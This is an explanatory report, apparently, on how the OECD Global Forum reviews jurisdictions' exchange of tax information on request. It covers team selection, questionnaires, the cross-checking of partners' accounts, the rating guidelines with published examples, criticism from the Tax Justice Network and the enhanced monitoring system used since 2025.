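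Data security had to be assessed sooner. A reply to a single request exposes one taxpayer or a small group, whereas a yearly bulk transfer may contain the accounts of everyone who lives in one country and banks in another. If the receiving authority leaks the file, nobody can undo the damage. Jurisdictions therefore have to send data only to "Interested Appropriate Partners", meaning those that want the information and meet the requirements on confidentiality and data safeguards. Each partner has to be checked against these requirements before the first file is sent. For exchange on request, confidentiality is one of ten elements (C.3), and not one of the five that generally decided whether a jurisdiction could proceed to Phase 2.

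### The costs of separation

The main drawback of two phases is the wait for evidence on practice. Members that have joined since the start of 2025 have their first review at least three years after joining. If they have received few requests, Phase 2 may start four years after that. The forum may therefore first examine how a jurisdiction treats requests seven years or more after it joins. According to a count reported by RegFollower, the forum had rated 129 members in the second round and had reviewed only the law of another 22.

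Jurisdictions that have completed only Phase 1 must report on how they are carrying out their recommendations, and the secretariat gives them feedback. In the meantime, the forum publishes no monitoring report on them, according to the OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026). There were 13 such jurisdictions in June 2026. A tax office elsewhere has to rely on an ageing report about the law and any experience of its own.

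A review of the law alone may also reward laws written to pass it. A government can copy another country's statute on company ownership, hire no one to enforce it, and still have the element rated as in place in Phase 1. The results for Anguilla and Curaçao fit this pattern, but they don't prove intent, since a small administration may pass a law in good faith and then struggle to apply it. Gaps between law and practice are common. Of the 217 recommendations that the OECD examined in its 2026 monitoring, 141 concerned practice and 76 the law. In 13 of its 23 new recommendations, the forum asked jurisdictions to show that recently changed laws worked.

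Combined reviews reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a government passes a new law just before its review, the assessors can read the law but have no record of its use. They can be fairly confident about a small amendment to a system that already works. For an entirely new obligation, they generally have to recommend monitoring and leave practice to be assessed in the follow-up, as they would after a separate Phase 1.

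## How evidence is gathered and a report is adopted

A combined review, which covers both law and practice, takes about a year, according to the OECD's *Schedule of Round 2 peer reviews* (2026). The Global Forum adopted the procedure for its second round, and the OECD reprinted it in its 2025 handbook, with a new system of follow-up. Suppose the forum launches a combined review of State S in April 2027. The assessors have to find out whether State S gives its partners the information they request, although they will see little or none of the correspondence.

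### The team and the period it examines

The team usually consists of two officials from other jurisdictions and one member of the secretariat, who coordinates the work. The officials must have practical experience of exchanging tax information, and they act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. The forum also trains officials for reviews. The OECD's *Global Forum delivers training on the standard on transparency* lists subjects including organising the visit, drafting recommendations and presenting the findings.

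The chair and vice-chairs of the Peer Review Group decide which jurisdictions supply the assessors, and choose mainly from the Group's members. One assessor should know the type of legal system that State S has, such as civil law or common law, and another should bring a different perspective. State S can give reasons why a particular jurisdiction should not take part, such as a conflict of interest. A chair or vice-chair whose own jurisdiction is under review takes no part in the choice.

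To assess practice, the team normally examines a three-year period. For a review launched in April 2027, this period runs from January 2024 to December 2026. The Group can add earlier years if a disaster or political turmoil disrupted the authorities' work for much of that time. A fixed period gives the team a definite set of requests to study, but the evidence is fairly old by the time the report is published. According to the OECD's *Global Forum publishes seven new peer review reports* (2023), the report on Saint Lucia, published in March 2023, covered requests received from July 2018 to June 2021. The team may also consider later changes in practice that it can verify, up to the Group's first discussion of the draft.

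### Questionnaires and the visit

The secretariat first sends a questionnaire to every member of the forum, and members have three weeks to answer. They report how often they exchange information with State S, what kinds of information they request, and how good and how prompt the replies are. They can report good experiences as well as difficulties. They can also comment on the requests State S sends them, for example if these are vague or incomplete.

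The team uses the answers to write questions for State S and sends them with a second, standard questionnaire on its law and practice. State S has six weeks to reply. It must supply statistics on the requests it received and how long it took to answer them, as well as its laws and other relevant documents, translated into English or French if necessary. If its answers are late or not detailed enough, the forum may defer the review, and the chair of the Group may write to the responsible minister. The letter probably matters more, since deferral helps a government that wants to avoid scrutiny.

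The team then visits State S for two to four days, or longer if necessary. It spends most of its time with the competent authority and the other offices that help to answer requests. It may also meet bank supervisors, the bar association, or firms that set up and administer companies, if they affect whether information is available. According to the OECD, meeting in person prevents misunderstandings, improves the draft and draws senior officials' attention to any deficiencies.

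State S and the team agree on the agenda for the visit, and State S finalises it at least a week in advance. State S could try to keep an awkward witness off the agenda, but the team may then be unable to conclude that State S meets the standard if it cannot meet a body that plays a specific part in the system.

### Comparing two accounts of one request

Suppose State R reports that it asked State S for three years of Company X's bank statements and received only one year's, 14 months later. State S replies that the request identified the wrong company and that State R took most of a year to correct the error. Either or both authorities may be at fault. The OECD describes cross-checking such claims as the core of the assessment of practice.

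The assessors generally do not see the request or the reply, because both identify a taxpayer and the standard itself requires such information to be kept confidential. State S must describe the facts in sufficient detail, and the team checks this description with State R. The OECD expects this process to be useful in itself, because it gets the two authorities to talk and may resolve the problem.

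If the accounts still differ, the team can ask for a redacted copy of the request or the reply, with all confidential information made illegible. In this example, a redacted request might show when State R wrote, which years it asked about and whether it explained why the statements were relevant. A redacted reply might show how many years State S covered. Neither could prove that the statements were complete. Both jurisdictions must agree on the redacted text, and the laws of both must permit its release. Either may also consider the whole request confidential.

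If the two jurisdictions cannot provide a redacted copy, this does not count against State S. The rule is fair to a jurisdiction whose own law, or whose partner, prevents disclosure. But it also lets a jurisdiction with a weak case withhold the best evidence without penalty. Both sides remain responsible for presenting the facts clearly to the Group.

The methodology does not specify whose account prevails if the team cannot reconcile State R's with State S's. The assessors have to weigh State R's input, considering how detailed it is and what kind of exchange relationship the two jurisdictions have. They can rely on State S's statements only as far as they can verify them. A dated list of late replies, supplied by a partner that sends many requests, should therefore carry more weight than a general complaint from a partner that sends few.

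### Failures that no partner reports

Cross-checking works best when a partner knows that something went wrong. A bank in State S might hold two accounts for Company X and disclose only one. State R would receive the statements on time, have no way of knowing about the second account, and report a good experience. When the OECD analysed 405 pieces of peer input on jurisdictions that had already been through a review, 70% came from peers who were satisfied with the exchange overall. Their satisfaction is good evidence about delays and communication, which partners can observe, but weaker evidence that the replies were complete.

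A partner may also notice a failure and not report it. State S receives the partners' answers so that it can respond to them, and a tax office that depends on State S's help may not want to offend it. The methodology gives members that exchange information with State S a particular responsibility to reply, but it sets no penalty for those that do not.

The assessors can make up for some of this by examining the system behind the replies. They look at who keeps the records, how State S supervises them, how it uses its compulsory powers, and whether its competent authority has enough staff. If nobody ever checks the ownership registers that companies keep, the team can criticise this even if every partner is satisfied. Examining the system can show that incomplete answers are likely, but it will rarely identify a particular incomplete answer.

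If a jurisdiction has never received a request, reviewers have no replies to examine. The Federated States of Micronesia had received none when the forum reviewed it in 2019, because it had no agreement under which anyone could ask it for tax information. The OECD reported that Micronesia's rules appeared to work adequately overall, but that this remained to be confirmed in practice. The forum nevertheless rated it Largely Compliant.

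### The timetable from draft to publication

After the visit, the secretariat writes the first draft and compares it with earlier reports, so that the forum judges similar facts consistently. The assessors comment on this draft and should make the same comparison as far as they can. State S then has six weeks to comment. It can correct errors and dispute findings, but the OECD warns that this is not an opportunity to rewrite the report. The table gives the time for each step, counted from the first questionnaire.

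| Step | Time allowed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Other members answer the peer questionnaire | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| State S answers its own questionnaire | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| The team visits State S | 2 to 4 days; no fixed date | Not counted |
| The secretariat drafts the report | 4 to 6 weeks | 13 to 15 weeks |
| The assessors comment | Up to 2 weeks | 15 to 17 weeks |
| The secretariat revises the draft and sends it to State S | Up to 1 week | 16 to 18 weeks |
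| State S comments | Up to 6 weeks | 22 to 24 weeks |
| The team revises the draft | Up to 2 weeks | 24 to 26 weeks |
| The Group studies the draft before its meeting | At least 7 weeks | 31 to 33 weeks |
| The approved report goes to all members | Up to 1 week | 32 to 34 weeks |
| Members may object | 3 weeks | 35 to 37 weeks |

The steps add up to a little over eight months, not counting the visit, the time needed to arrange it and any wait for the Group's next meeting. Missing a meeting may delay a draft by three or four months.

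The actual length of a review varies. Namibia's combined review took between 10 and 13 months. The forum launched it in the third quarter of 2025 and published the result on 29 July 2026, as reported in the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). Cambodia's review took between 16 and 19 months. It began in the last quarter of 2024, and the report came out on 29 April 2026 with those listed in the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026).

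State S can still improve its law while the review is under way. The team takes account of any legislation in force on the day the draft first goes to the Group, about six months after the first questionnaire. State S receives the draft about eight weeks before that date, which may be enough time to amend a regulation but is seldom enough to pass a major act. The report can mention later changes, but they do not affect the assessment.

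### The Group's readings and the consensus rule

Members of the Group have four weeks to comment in writing. If the team and State S agree on the text, and no member raises a substantial comment or objection, the Group approves the draft without discussing it. Otherwise the team replies to each comment in a table, and the Group discusses the draft at its next meeting.

At the first reading, the assessors present the ten elements one at a time. State S can respond on each before the other members ask questions. Delegations should not normally raise points they have not already made in writing, so that State S has a fair chance to prepare. If the Group wants changes, the team revises the text, and a second reading follows at the same meeting. If the second reading fails, the team revises the draft again, and the next meeting deals only with the unresolved issues. If the draft fails again there,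 it goes to the Steering Group, which puts it on the agenda of the forum's next plenary.

The Group approves reports by consensus, which here means no single jurisdiction can block one. If State S belongs to the Group, it attends only as the jurisdiction under review and takes no part in the decision on its report. Without these rules, a government could veto its own bad grade or get a close ally to do so.

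Once the Group has approved the report, it goes to all members of the forum, who adopt it if none objects within three weeks. A single objection, including one from State S, ends the written procedure. The Steering Group then either returns the report to the Group or puts it on the agenda of the next plenary. Because the plenary meets once a year, one member can delay a report for months but cannot block it.

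The methodology does not specify how many jurisdictions must object to block a report, so in principle a few allied governments could block one. But if the forum fails to adopt a report, it must publish an explanation that identifies the disputed issues and names the objecting jurisdictions.

### What the public can see

The secretariat publishes each adopted report on the forum's website. State S can respond in an annex, where it may describe recent reforms or its plans to correct weaknesses. The annex does not represent the forum's views.

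Most of the material behind the report stays confidential, including the partners' answers to their questionnaire, the drafts and the Group's discussions. State S's answers are also confidential unless it, the team and the secretariat all agree to release them. A partner that could be recognised in the draft may ask for changes to hide its identity from the Group and the public, though State S will already know who it is. The OECD argues that confidentiality makes frank evaluation possible, which is plausible because few tax offices would criticise a partner in public and then ask it for help. However, outsiders cannot check whether a published report reflects the complaints the team received.

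### Officials as judges of other officials

Campaigners have objected to this closed procedure since the early years. Meinzer (2012), in *The Creeping Futility of the Global Forum's Peer Reviews*, a briefing for the Tax Justice Network, complained that civil society had no part in it, unlike at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations. He wrote that it looked to outsiders like "chaps talking with chaps", and he wanted outside experts without conflicts of interest at every stage. John Christensen, then the network's director, asked for independent experts from civil society in comments published in Tax Research UK's *New study reveals serious flaws in OECD's tax evasion crackdown* (2012). The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was also calling for improvements, according to International Tax Review's *TJN and ICC demand improvements to peer review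 process*.

The Global Forum treats peer review as a process between governments, in which a report ultimately reflects the views of the reviewed jurisdiction's peers. Business and civil society therefore have no formal part in the evaluation. They can send in information before a review, because the forum publishes its schedule, but the methodology does not require the review team to respond.

This answer mostly describes the arrangement and does little to justify it. Protecting taxpayers' data is not a strong reason to exclude outsiders either, since the assessors themselves generally do not see the requests. Better reasons for using officials are that they have experience of requests and that tax offices may speak more freely to them. Adding an outside expert to the team, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, would preserve much of this openness.

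The procedure limits what two lenient assessors could do, because the secretariat writes the draft, 30 jurisdictions examine it, and every member can object. But these safeguards also depend on officials, and Meinzer considered the secretariat itself too dependent on the OECD and its members' interests. He also argued that, without comprehensive statistics on exchanges, nobody could tell whether the exercise was more than window-dressing. The forum has since partly addressed this criticism by publishing figures on the requests that monitored jurisdictions receive and how quickly they answer. Meinzer acknowledged in 2012 that the reviews were already deeper and more accurate than the forum's earlier annual assessments.

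### Reviews of non-members

The forum also reviews some non-members, to keep jurisdictions from gaining an advantage by staying outside. Any member can suggest a candidate, and the full membership must approve the choice. Before the review starts, the forum tells the jurisdiction that it may join if it commits to the standard, accepts a review and pays the membership fee.

A non-member that declines to join can generally take part in its review as a member would, but it has no say in forming the consensus. If it refuses to cooperate, the team writes the report from the best information available. The OECD's schedule for the second round identifies two such non-members, Micronesia and Nicaragua. New Caledonia is not a member either, but it is part of France, which asked the forum to review it.

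Nicaragua did not take part in its review, so the team relied mainly on public material. The OECD reported in March 2023 that this material established that bank secrecy prevented the exchange of banking information, but did not support a positive conclusion about practice. The forum rated Nicaragua Non-Compliant. The bank secrecy finding rests on published law, so a visit probably would not have changed it. The evidence on practice was much thinner, but if jurisdictions could improve their results by staying silent, they would have little reason to cooperate.

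### Who pays

The forum's budget pays travel and daily expenses for the secretariat's staff, and governments that provide assessors pay these expenses for their own officials. Each member of the Group should expect to supply assessors for as many as six to eight reviews over the second round, depending on its size. Assessors may work on several reviews at once, which reduces travel and, according to the OECD, gives them a better basis for comparison.

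State S pays to answer the questionnaire, translate its laws, hire any interpreters, organise the visit and send its officials to meetings to defend its position. For a small tax administration, the staff time may be a heavier burden than the money, because the few people who can answer the questionnaire often also handle requests for information.

Meinzer doubted that developing countries received enough in return. A review examines whether a country can supply information about foreigners who hold assets there, and he asked how many Europeans or North Americans hide money in the banks of poor countries. The objection is strongest for a country that neither receives nor sends many requests. A country whose residents keep money abroad can benefit when other jurisdictions are reviewed, but only if its tax office has the staff to send requests and follow them up.

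## How findings become ratings

By the end of a combined review, the assessors have many findings about State S, including gaps in its law, late replies, and rules that nobody has yet tested. The OECD's assessment note explains how to turn these findings into ratings. The assessors first judge the law on each element, then combine that judgment with the evidence on practice to rate the element. Finally, they propose one overall rating for State S.

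### Determinations on the law

The judgement on the law is called a determination, and every element except C.5 receives one. An element is "in place" if the law has no material deficiency. It "needs improvement" if a deficiency affects a material aspect of it. It is "not in place" if the deficiency is so fundamental that it may widely prevent exchange, for example if State S has no agreement with any relevant jurisdiction.

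Much therefore depends on what counts as material. One passage of the note defines a material deficiency as one that prevents the implementation of a core aspect of the element, and another defines it as one that directly relates to key aspects of the element. The second definition is wider, since a deficiency can relate to a key aspect without preventing its implementation. The OECD's examples of material deficiencies are a failure to require ownership information for a particular type of company and an inability to obtain certain types of information.

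The scope of a gap matters too. Suppose State S does not require ownership records for an old type of company. If only 40 such companies survive and no partner has ever asked about one, the assessors may still find that the element is in place. If there are 40,000 and foreigners often use them, the same gap is clearly material. Assessors therefore need some facts about a jurisdiction even to judge its law.

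### Ratings for the elements

Each element then receives one of four ratings, which depend mainly on how far any material deficiency affects exchange.

| Rating | State of the element | Effect of material deficiencies on exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Fully implemented | No material deficiencies |
| Largely Compliant | Implemented to a large extent | Limited, or too little experience to tell |
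| Partially Compliant | Only partly implemented | Significant |
| Non-Compliant | Not implemented | Fundamental |

The effect can be actual or likely, so State S can receive a lower rating before any request has failed. For this reason, the first-round jurisdictions whose law allowed no exception to prior notice were rated Partially Compliant on B.2. The OECD reasoned that ensuring such an exception exists is the key aspect of B.2, so a jurisdiction without one could not be "largely" compliant. Assessors must judge likely effects from the facts of the case and the scope of the gap, not from speculation.

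The OECD concedes that the line between Largely and Partially Compliant is difficult to draw. An effect is significant if it involves many cases or a key aspect of the element, and fundamental if it covers most or all of the key aspects, but neither test has a numerical threshold.

The determination limits the rating. If the law needs improvement, the element can be at most Largely Compliant, even if the assessors find no problem in practice. It is not expected to be rated Non-Compliant unless practice also has major gaps. If the law is not in place, the element is generally Non-Compliant, and it can be Partially Compliant only if there is positive evidence that exchange works anyway. This might apply if State S had no legal power to demand bank statements but its banks had always supplied them voluntarily. An absence of complaints would presumably not be enough.

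A jurisdiction with good law can still receive a lower rating because of its practice. An element that is in place is generally rated Compliant unless the assessors have substantial criticism of practice, in which case the rating depends on how serious the criticism is. Anguilla and Curaçao received lower ratings for this reason in the first round.

### Recommendations in the box and in the text

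Whenever assessors find a deficiency, they recommend that the jurisdiction correct it. The more important recommendations appear in a box, divided into law and practice, at the end of the discussion of each element. Each recommendation in the box comes with a short description of the underlying problem. Like the standard itself, an in-box recommendation should make the required result clear and leave the method to the jurisdiction. According to the OECD, the 81 jurisdictions in the first half of the current monitoring round had 657 in-box recommendations, or about eight each.

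Other recommendations appear only in the text of the report and in an annex. They concern issues that have had a negligible impact at most and are unlikely to have more now, but could become important if circumstances change. One example might be a gap in the rules for a type of trust that nobody uses. Several small deficiencies can add up, so the OECD asks assessors to consider their cumulative effect before rating an element Compliant.

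Whether a criticism goes in the box or the text can affect the rating. If the law is in place and the box contains no recommendation on practice, the element will generally be rated Compliant. State S therefore has good reason to argue that a criticism belongs in the text when the Peer Review Group discusses its report.

In-box recommendations also include many that ask a jurisdiction to monitor an untested law or practice. The law need not be new. Under B.1, for example, State S may have had the power to compel banks for years without ever needing it for a foreign request. Two reports from 2026 contain such recommendations. The OECD said that El Salvador should monitor whether information held by banks can be accessed and exchanged in all cases. In July, it reported that Tanzania, which has few treaty partners and little experience of exchange, needs to monitor its organisational resources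 and processes.

To have a monitoring recommendation lifted, the jurisdiction must report how it monitored the matter, for how long and with what results, with statistics where appropriate. Such a recommendation usually keeps an important element at Largely Compliant, so that rating can mean either that assessors found a limited fault or that they found no fault but had too little evidence to be confident.

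### One problem under two elements

Some elements overlap, so a single problem can lower two ratings. When bank secrecy counts under both B.1 and C.1, a more serious defect in B.1 lowers the determination for C.1 further, although one amendment might fix both.

When rating practice, the OECD tries to avoid this double counting. Suppose State S answers requests late only because its banks resist handing over records. The assessors lower the rating for B.1 and mention the delay under C.5 without marking State S down again. If requests also sit unread in the competent authority's office, that separate problem counts under C.5.

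The difference in treatment is defensible because the treaty obligation and the domestic power are separate legal requirements, whereas one late reply is a single event. But a legal defect in access to information therefore affects the overall result more than an equally harmful defect that falls under only one element.

### Statistics and complaints

The Global Forum has not set numerical thresholds for rating practice, such as a minimum share of replies within 90 days. Jurisdictions are expected to keep general statistics on how quickly they reply, but the OECD tells assessors to use the figures to support a wider analysis and not as a conclusion in themselves. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Jurisdictions also keep their figures differently, which makes comparisons unreliable.

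The number of requests also varies widely between countries. The Philippines received 78 in the three years covered by its 2018 report, according to BusinessWorld's *OECD finds Philippines ‘largely compliant’ with standards vs tax fraud*. The United States received more than 2,600 in its three-year period, and Ghana received eight. One late reply is about 0.04% of the American total, 1.3% of the Philippine total and 12.5% of Ghana's.

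Ghana was still rated Non-Compliant for C.5, and the reasons for the delays support that rating better than any percentage could. According to Ghana's report, as quoted in the Tax Justice Network's *OECD stretches the truth to give the US a better transparency rating* (2018), the authorities had processed five of the eight requests. One reply took between 180 days and a year and the other four took longer, although the tax authority or another public office already held the information. Four requests had reached the revenue authority between March and September 2016, but its exchange unit did not receive them until January 2017. A busier authority with the same internal procedures would probably have had the same delays.

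A complex request can excuse a delay, but the OECD limits what counts as complex. Complex cases commonly involve information that is not routinely available and may require a special audit or investigation. A request for the transactions on an identified bank account is routine, even if the authority has to use its legal powers to get them.

Missing statistics do not count against a jurisdiction if the other evidence is good. But if State S claims that it inspects every company's ownership records every three years and cannot produce any figures, the assessors should be cautious about believing it. They should also be cautious about a complaint from a single partner, and must work out whether it concerns an isolated case or a general weakness. If that partner sends most of the requests, the assessors should look at how State S has handled the others.

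### From ten ratings to one

The overall rating uses the same four grades. The forum developed four guidelines for it during the first round:

- If all ten elements are Compliant, the overall rating should be Compliant.
- If one or more elements are Non-Compliant, the overall rating is not expected to be Compliant.
- If two or more elements are Largely Compliant, the overall rating is generally no higher than Largely Compliant.
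- If three or more elements are Partially Compliant, the overall rating is generally no higher than Partially Compliant.

Suppose the assessors rate seven of State S's elements Compliant. Ownership information (A.1) is Partially Compliant because many companies have not recorded their beneficial owners. Timeliness (C.5) is also Partially Compliant because many replies take over a year. Accounting records (A.2) are Largely Compliant, since a few companies could not produce their invoices.

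The first two guidelines do not apply. The third does if "Largely Compliant" is read as "Largely Compliant or lower". This is the sensible reading, because under a literal one only one element would count, and State S would escape the limit because its other two weak elements are worse. Three elements therefore count, and the overall rating can generally be no higher than Largely Compliant. The fourth guideline does not apply, since only two elements are Partially Compliant. The likely result is therefore Largely Compliant.

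Now suppose the Peer Review Group decides that the missing invoices had a significant effect on exchange, and lowers A.2 to Partially Compliant. State S now has three Partially Compliant elements, so its overall rating generally cannot be higher than Partially Compliant. One decision on the hardest boundary in the system has changed the overall result, even though the other seven elements are still Compliant.

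An average would work differently. If Compliant were worth three points, Largely Compliant two, Partially Compliant one and Non-Compliant none, State S would have 25 points before the change and 24 after it. A jurisdiction with ten Largely Compliant elements would have only 20 points, but the guidelines would still allow it an overall rating of Largely Compliant. The guidelines penalize a few serious weaknesses more than many slight ones, which is reasonable because one serious failure can stop a request.

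### What the guidelines leave open

Unless every element is Compliant, the guidelines set only upper limits on the overall rating. They don't specify when a jurisdiction should be Non-Compliant overall, or what rating it should get with one Partially Compliant element and nine Compliant ones. Assessors are also supposed to consider the relative importance of the elements, but the note assigns no weights to the elements.

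The largest gap in the guidelines concerns a single Non-Compliant element, which is expected to rule out an overall rating of Compliant but leaves the other three grades possible. The table applies the guidelines to the two versions of State S and to three published results, with "or lower" added to the third guideline. The figures for Mauritius are from the Mauritius Revenue Authority's *Mauritius Peer Review by Global Forum*, and those for Ghana and the United States are from the Tax Justice Network.

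| Jurisdiction | Compliant | Largely Compliant | Partially Compliant | Non-Compliant | Usual upper limit | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2014 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Largely Compliant | Largely Compliant |
| United States, 2018 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Largely Compliant | Largely Compliant |
| Ghana, second round | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Largely Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| State S, before the change | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Largely Compliant | Invented case |
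| State S, after the change | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Partially Compliant | Invented case |

Ghana's overall rating was one grade below the limit. The Tax Justice Network attributes this to the Non-Compliant rating on C.5. The written guidelines neither required nor ruled out the lower overall rating.

The forum gave Gabon a harsher overall rating, Non-Compliant, in April 2026, mainly because of its small network of agreements, according to the OECD. Gabon signed the multilateral convention in 2014, but the convention has not yet entered into force there, so 140 potential partners cannot send it requests. Gabon's rating for its network of agreements fell from Compliant in 2016 to Non-Compliant. The forum rated it Partially Compliant on each of ownership, accounting and banking information.

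The difference between the two results is understandable, because Ghana's partners could send requests but waited too long for answers, while most of Gabon's potential partners could not send them at all. Still, a reader with only the four guidelines could not have predicted either result.

### Judgement and precedent

The OECD defends this openness in its note, saying that the guidelines were never meant as inflexible rules and that the overall rating "cannot be a purely mechanical exercise". The assessors and the Group are supposed to consider all the circumstances, including how each deficiency affects exchange in practice. There is a good case for this, because a formula that used only the ratings would treat two jurisdictions that are Partially Compliant on ownership information alike, even if one has a few hundred companies and the other sells thousands to foreigners every month.

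Judgement also has drawbacks. It gives governments room to negotiate, and those with more staff and influence may negotiate better. A fixed formula would be cruder, but any outsider could check whether the forum had applied it.

Precedent is meant to limit this judgement. If an earlier published report dealt with similar facts or a similar legal gap, the assessors and the Group must consider how the forum rated them. They may decide differently if other considerations justify it. The OECD calls consistency critical to the forum's credibility, and asks the Group to examine its decisions for consistency during the second round.

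Following precedent makes ratings more consistent, but not necessarily right. If the first few decisions on a new requirement are too lenient, later reviewers will have a reason to repeat the mistake. The forum anticipated this problem and, in the first round, assigned no ratings until it had reviewed a representative group of jurisdictions. It considered such a delay impractical in the second round, but planned for the Group to compare several reports at its first rating meeting before settling any ratings. The OECD suggested waiting until at least 10 to 14 reports were ready.

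### What one grade hides

The 2018 report on the United States shows how much an overall rating can leave out. The OECD called the country's exchange of information program "robust", and its partners considered it very important and reliable. But the United States was rated only Partially Compliant on ownership information. The law did not require anyone to identify all beneficial owners in line with the standard, and the authorities did too little to check reported information. With one Partially Compliant element and four Largely Compliant ones, the guidelines still allowed an overall rating of Largely Compliant.

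The Tax Justice Network called this outrageous, given that Ghana already had a register of beneficial owners and received a lower overall rating. Its argument relies partly on a stricter test than the forum's. The network accepts ownership information only if companies and trusts must register it with a government authority, which the forum's standard does not require. But the network also points out that the FATF had rated the United States Non-Compliant in 2016 on the transparency of companies' ownership. That finding is harder to dismiss, because the FATF applies the same concept of a beneficial owner as the forum.

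An overall rating is also a poor guide to what a particular partner can expect. When the United States was reviewed, it had no exchange relationship in force with 38 of its 129 partners, largely because it had ratified none of the agreements awaiting its approval since July 2010. Tax offices in those 38 jurisdictions could not rely on the agreements their governments had signed, however well American officials handled requests from elsewhere.

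The rating also does not reflect how much depends on a jurisdiction's compliance. The Tax Justice Network estimated that the United States had about 22% of the world market in offshore financial services and Ghana had 0.0025%. A gap in American ownership records could therefore matter to far more foreign tax offices than a gap in Ghana's. Because the forum assesses every jurisdiction against the same standard, its ratings are a fair basis for comparing conduct but a poor guide to where hidden money is likely to be.

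The OECD wants the overall rating to recognise progress and to identify jurisdictions that are out of step with the rest. A single grade is useful for this because a finance minister or journalist is more likely to notice one grade than ten. It is less useful for telling the better jurisdictions apart, since 91% of those fully reviewed since 2016 are in the top two grades. Belize, for example, was rated Largely Compliant in 2026 although complete accounting information was unavailable in many cases.

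Ratings also become outdated. The OECD (2026) still lists the United States as Largely Compliant based on its 2018 review, which covered requests from 2014 to 2016 and the law as it stood in April 2018. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 later required the Treasury to set up a register of beneficial owners, but the Treasury has since moved to exempt most of the companies the register was meant to cover. Under an interim rule described in Open Ownership's *Comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule* (2025), only "foreign reporting companies" have to report their owners. In *Corporate Transparency* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, urged the Treasury to address the resulting gaps.

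In June 2026 the OECD asked the United States to make accurate and up-to-date ownership information available for companies and trusts (Bloomberg Law, *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information*, 2026). According to Pinner's *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2026), the country was still rated only Partially Compliant on this point, partly because its tax forms used a "deficient" definition of a beneficial owner.

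## Follow-up after a report

A review describes a jurisdiction's law and practice over a few years, and both can change soon afterwards. The Global Forum therefore keeps asking jurisdictions what they have done about its recommendations, and it can review them again. During the second round, it relied at first on the jurisdictions' own accounts. In 2021 it also began asking their partners, and in 2025 it replaced the whole system.

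### Yearly self-assessments and supplementary reviews

Under the earlier system, a jurisdiction with open recommendations sent the secretariat a self-assessment by 30 June each year. For each in-box recommendation, it stated whether it had fully addressed the problem, was addressing it or had not addressed it, and briefly described its actions. The secretariat summarised the answers in a note for the Peer Review Group. Under the OECD's 2021 methodology, the note mainly covered overall progress, though it could identify recommendations on which a jurisdiction had not begun to act.

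A jurisdiction that wanted a better rating had to request a supplementary review, in which assessors examined its progress. The forum introduced these reviews in 2011 for jurisdictions that had completed Phase 1, and in 2013 for those that had completed Phase 2. The Group could also open a supplementary review itself if a jurisdiction appeared to have slipped back.

Self-assessment is risky because the government that knows most about its progress also has the most to gain from exaggerating it. State S might report that it had fully addressed a recommendation on late replies because it had hired two more officials, even though the replies were still late. Such a report need not be dishonest, since officials in State S know what they sent but not whether it reached State R in time to be useful in an audit. The form also included a question about other relevant developments, but State S could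 report a new problem only if it had noticed it and was willing to admit it.

The forum decided that from 2021 all members could comment each year on their dealings with reviewed jurisdictions, both to make the process more robust and to confirm that cooperation continued after a report came out. The secretariat checked the comments and passed them on in mid-May, and the jurisdiction had to answer any criticism in its self-assessment. If the two sides could not settle a problem, the Group's chair could write to the jurisdiction, or the Group could open a supplementary review. Members did not have to comment, so a lack of comments did not prove that a jurisdiction was cooperating well.

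### The system in use since 2025

By November 2023 the forum had fully reviewed 106 jurisdictions in the second round. That month it adopted a new system, which has applied since January 2025 to jurisdictions that have completed their second-round review. According to the OECD's 2025 handbook, the forum anticipates no third round for now. Instead, it regularly checks every reviewed jurisdiction through desk-based enhanced monitoring. In-depth reviews, which replace supplementary reviews, reassess one jurisdiction and can give it new ratings. Thematic reviews examine one issue across all members.

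This saves a great deal of work. A full review takes about a year, and most jurisdictions already have one of the top two ratings, so assessors would probably have spent much of a third round confirming what they knew. The drawback is that a rating now stays in place, however old it is, unless the jurisdiction asks for an in-depth review or the Group takes action. The forum plans to assess the new system after four years and to add automatic exchange to it later.

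### How enhanced monitoring works

The forum has divided the jurisdictions into two groups and monitors them in turn. A round should normally take two years, but the forum has spread the first round over 2025 to 2027. It planned to finish the first group by the end of 2026 and monitor the second in 2027.

Suppose State S is in the first group. From November 2024 to January 2025, other members could fill in a questionnaire about their exchanges with State S in 2023 and 2024. It covered the number and type of requests, the speed of the replies and whether status updates had arrived. It also covered whether their experience with State S had changed since earlier years, which helps to spot decline.

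State S then had six weeks, until 31 March 2025, to send its self-assessment. As before, it had to say how far it had carried out each recommendation. It also had to supply statistics on requests received and answered, report any new laws or court decisions that affected exchange, and respond to criticism from partners. All 82 jurisdictions that had to send one in 2025 did so.

The secretariat compares the two accounts and consults both sides. It tries to help them resolve problems that affect only the two of them, such as a request that went to the wrong email address. Problems that may affect other partners go to an assessment panel. The secretariat must also involve the panel if State S and the complaining partner disagree about how far the problem extends, so State S cannot keep a complaint from the panel by calling it a misunderstanding between two offices.

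The panel for the first round has 11 members, all officials with experience of exchange on request, who serve in a personal capacity. It usually has about four weeks to consider a case and may question both jurisdictions. A member from the jurisdiction concerned must stay out of the discussion. The panel advises on whether to take adverse action, such as lowering a rating, and on requests to stop reporting from jurisdictions that think they have dealt with all their recommendations. According to the OECD, the panel took part in 10 of the first 39 reports, five involving possible adverse action and five involving requests to stop reporting.

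The Peer Review and Monitoring Group then decides the status of each recommendation and approves the report on State S. The plenary adopts the report, and the forum publishes it with State S's response. No single jurisdiction can block it. The public can now see which recommendations State S has left open and what the Group thinks of the state's explanation, which is a large change from the earlier system.

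### Open and closed recommendations

The table shows the statuses that a recommendation can have, and how many recommendations had each by June 2026, according to the OECD.

| Status | When it applies | What the jurisdiction must do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered addressed | The panel is satisfied with a detailed report, and the Group agrees | Nothing more until an in-depth review | 69, including those provisionally addressed |
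| Considered provisionally addressed | The Group is confident from the desk-based analysis that the jurisdiction has solved the problem | Keep its information up to date in case of a closer check | Included above |
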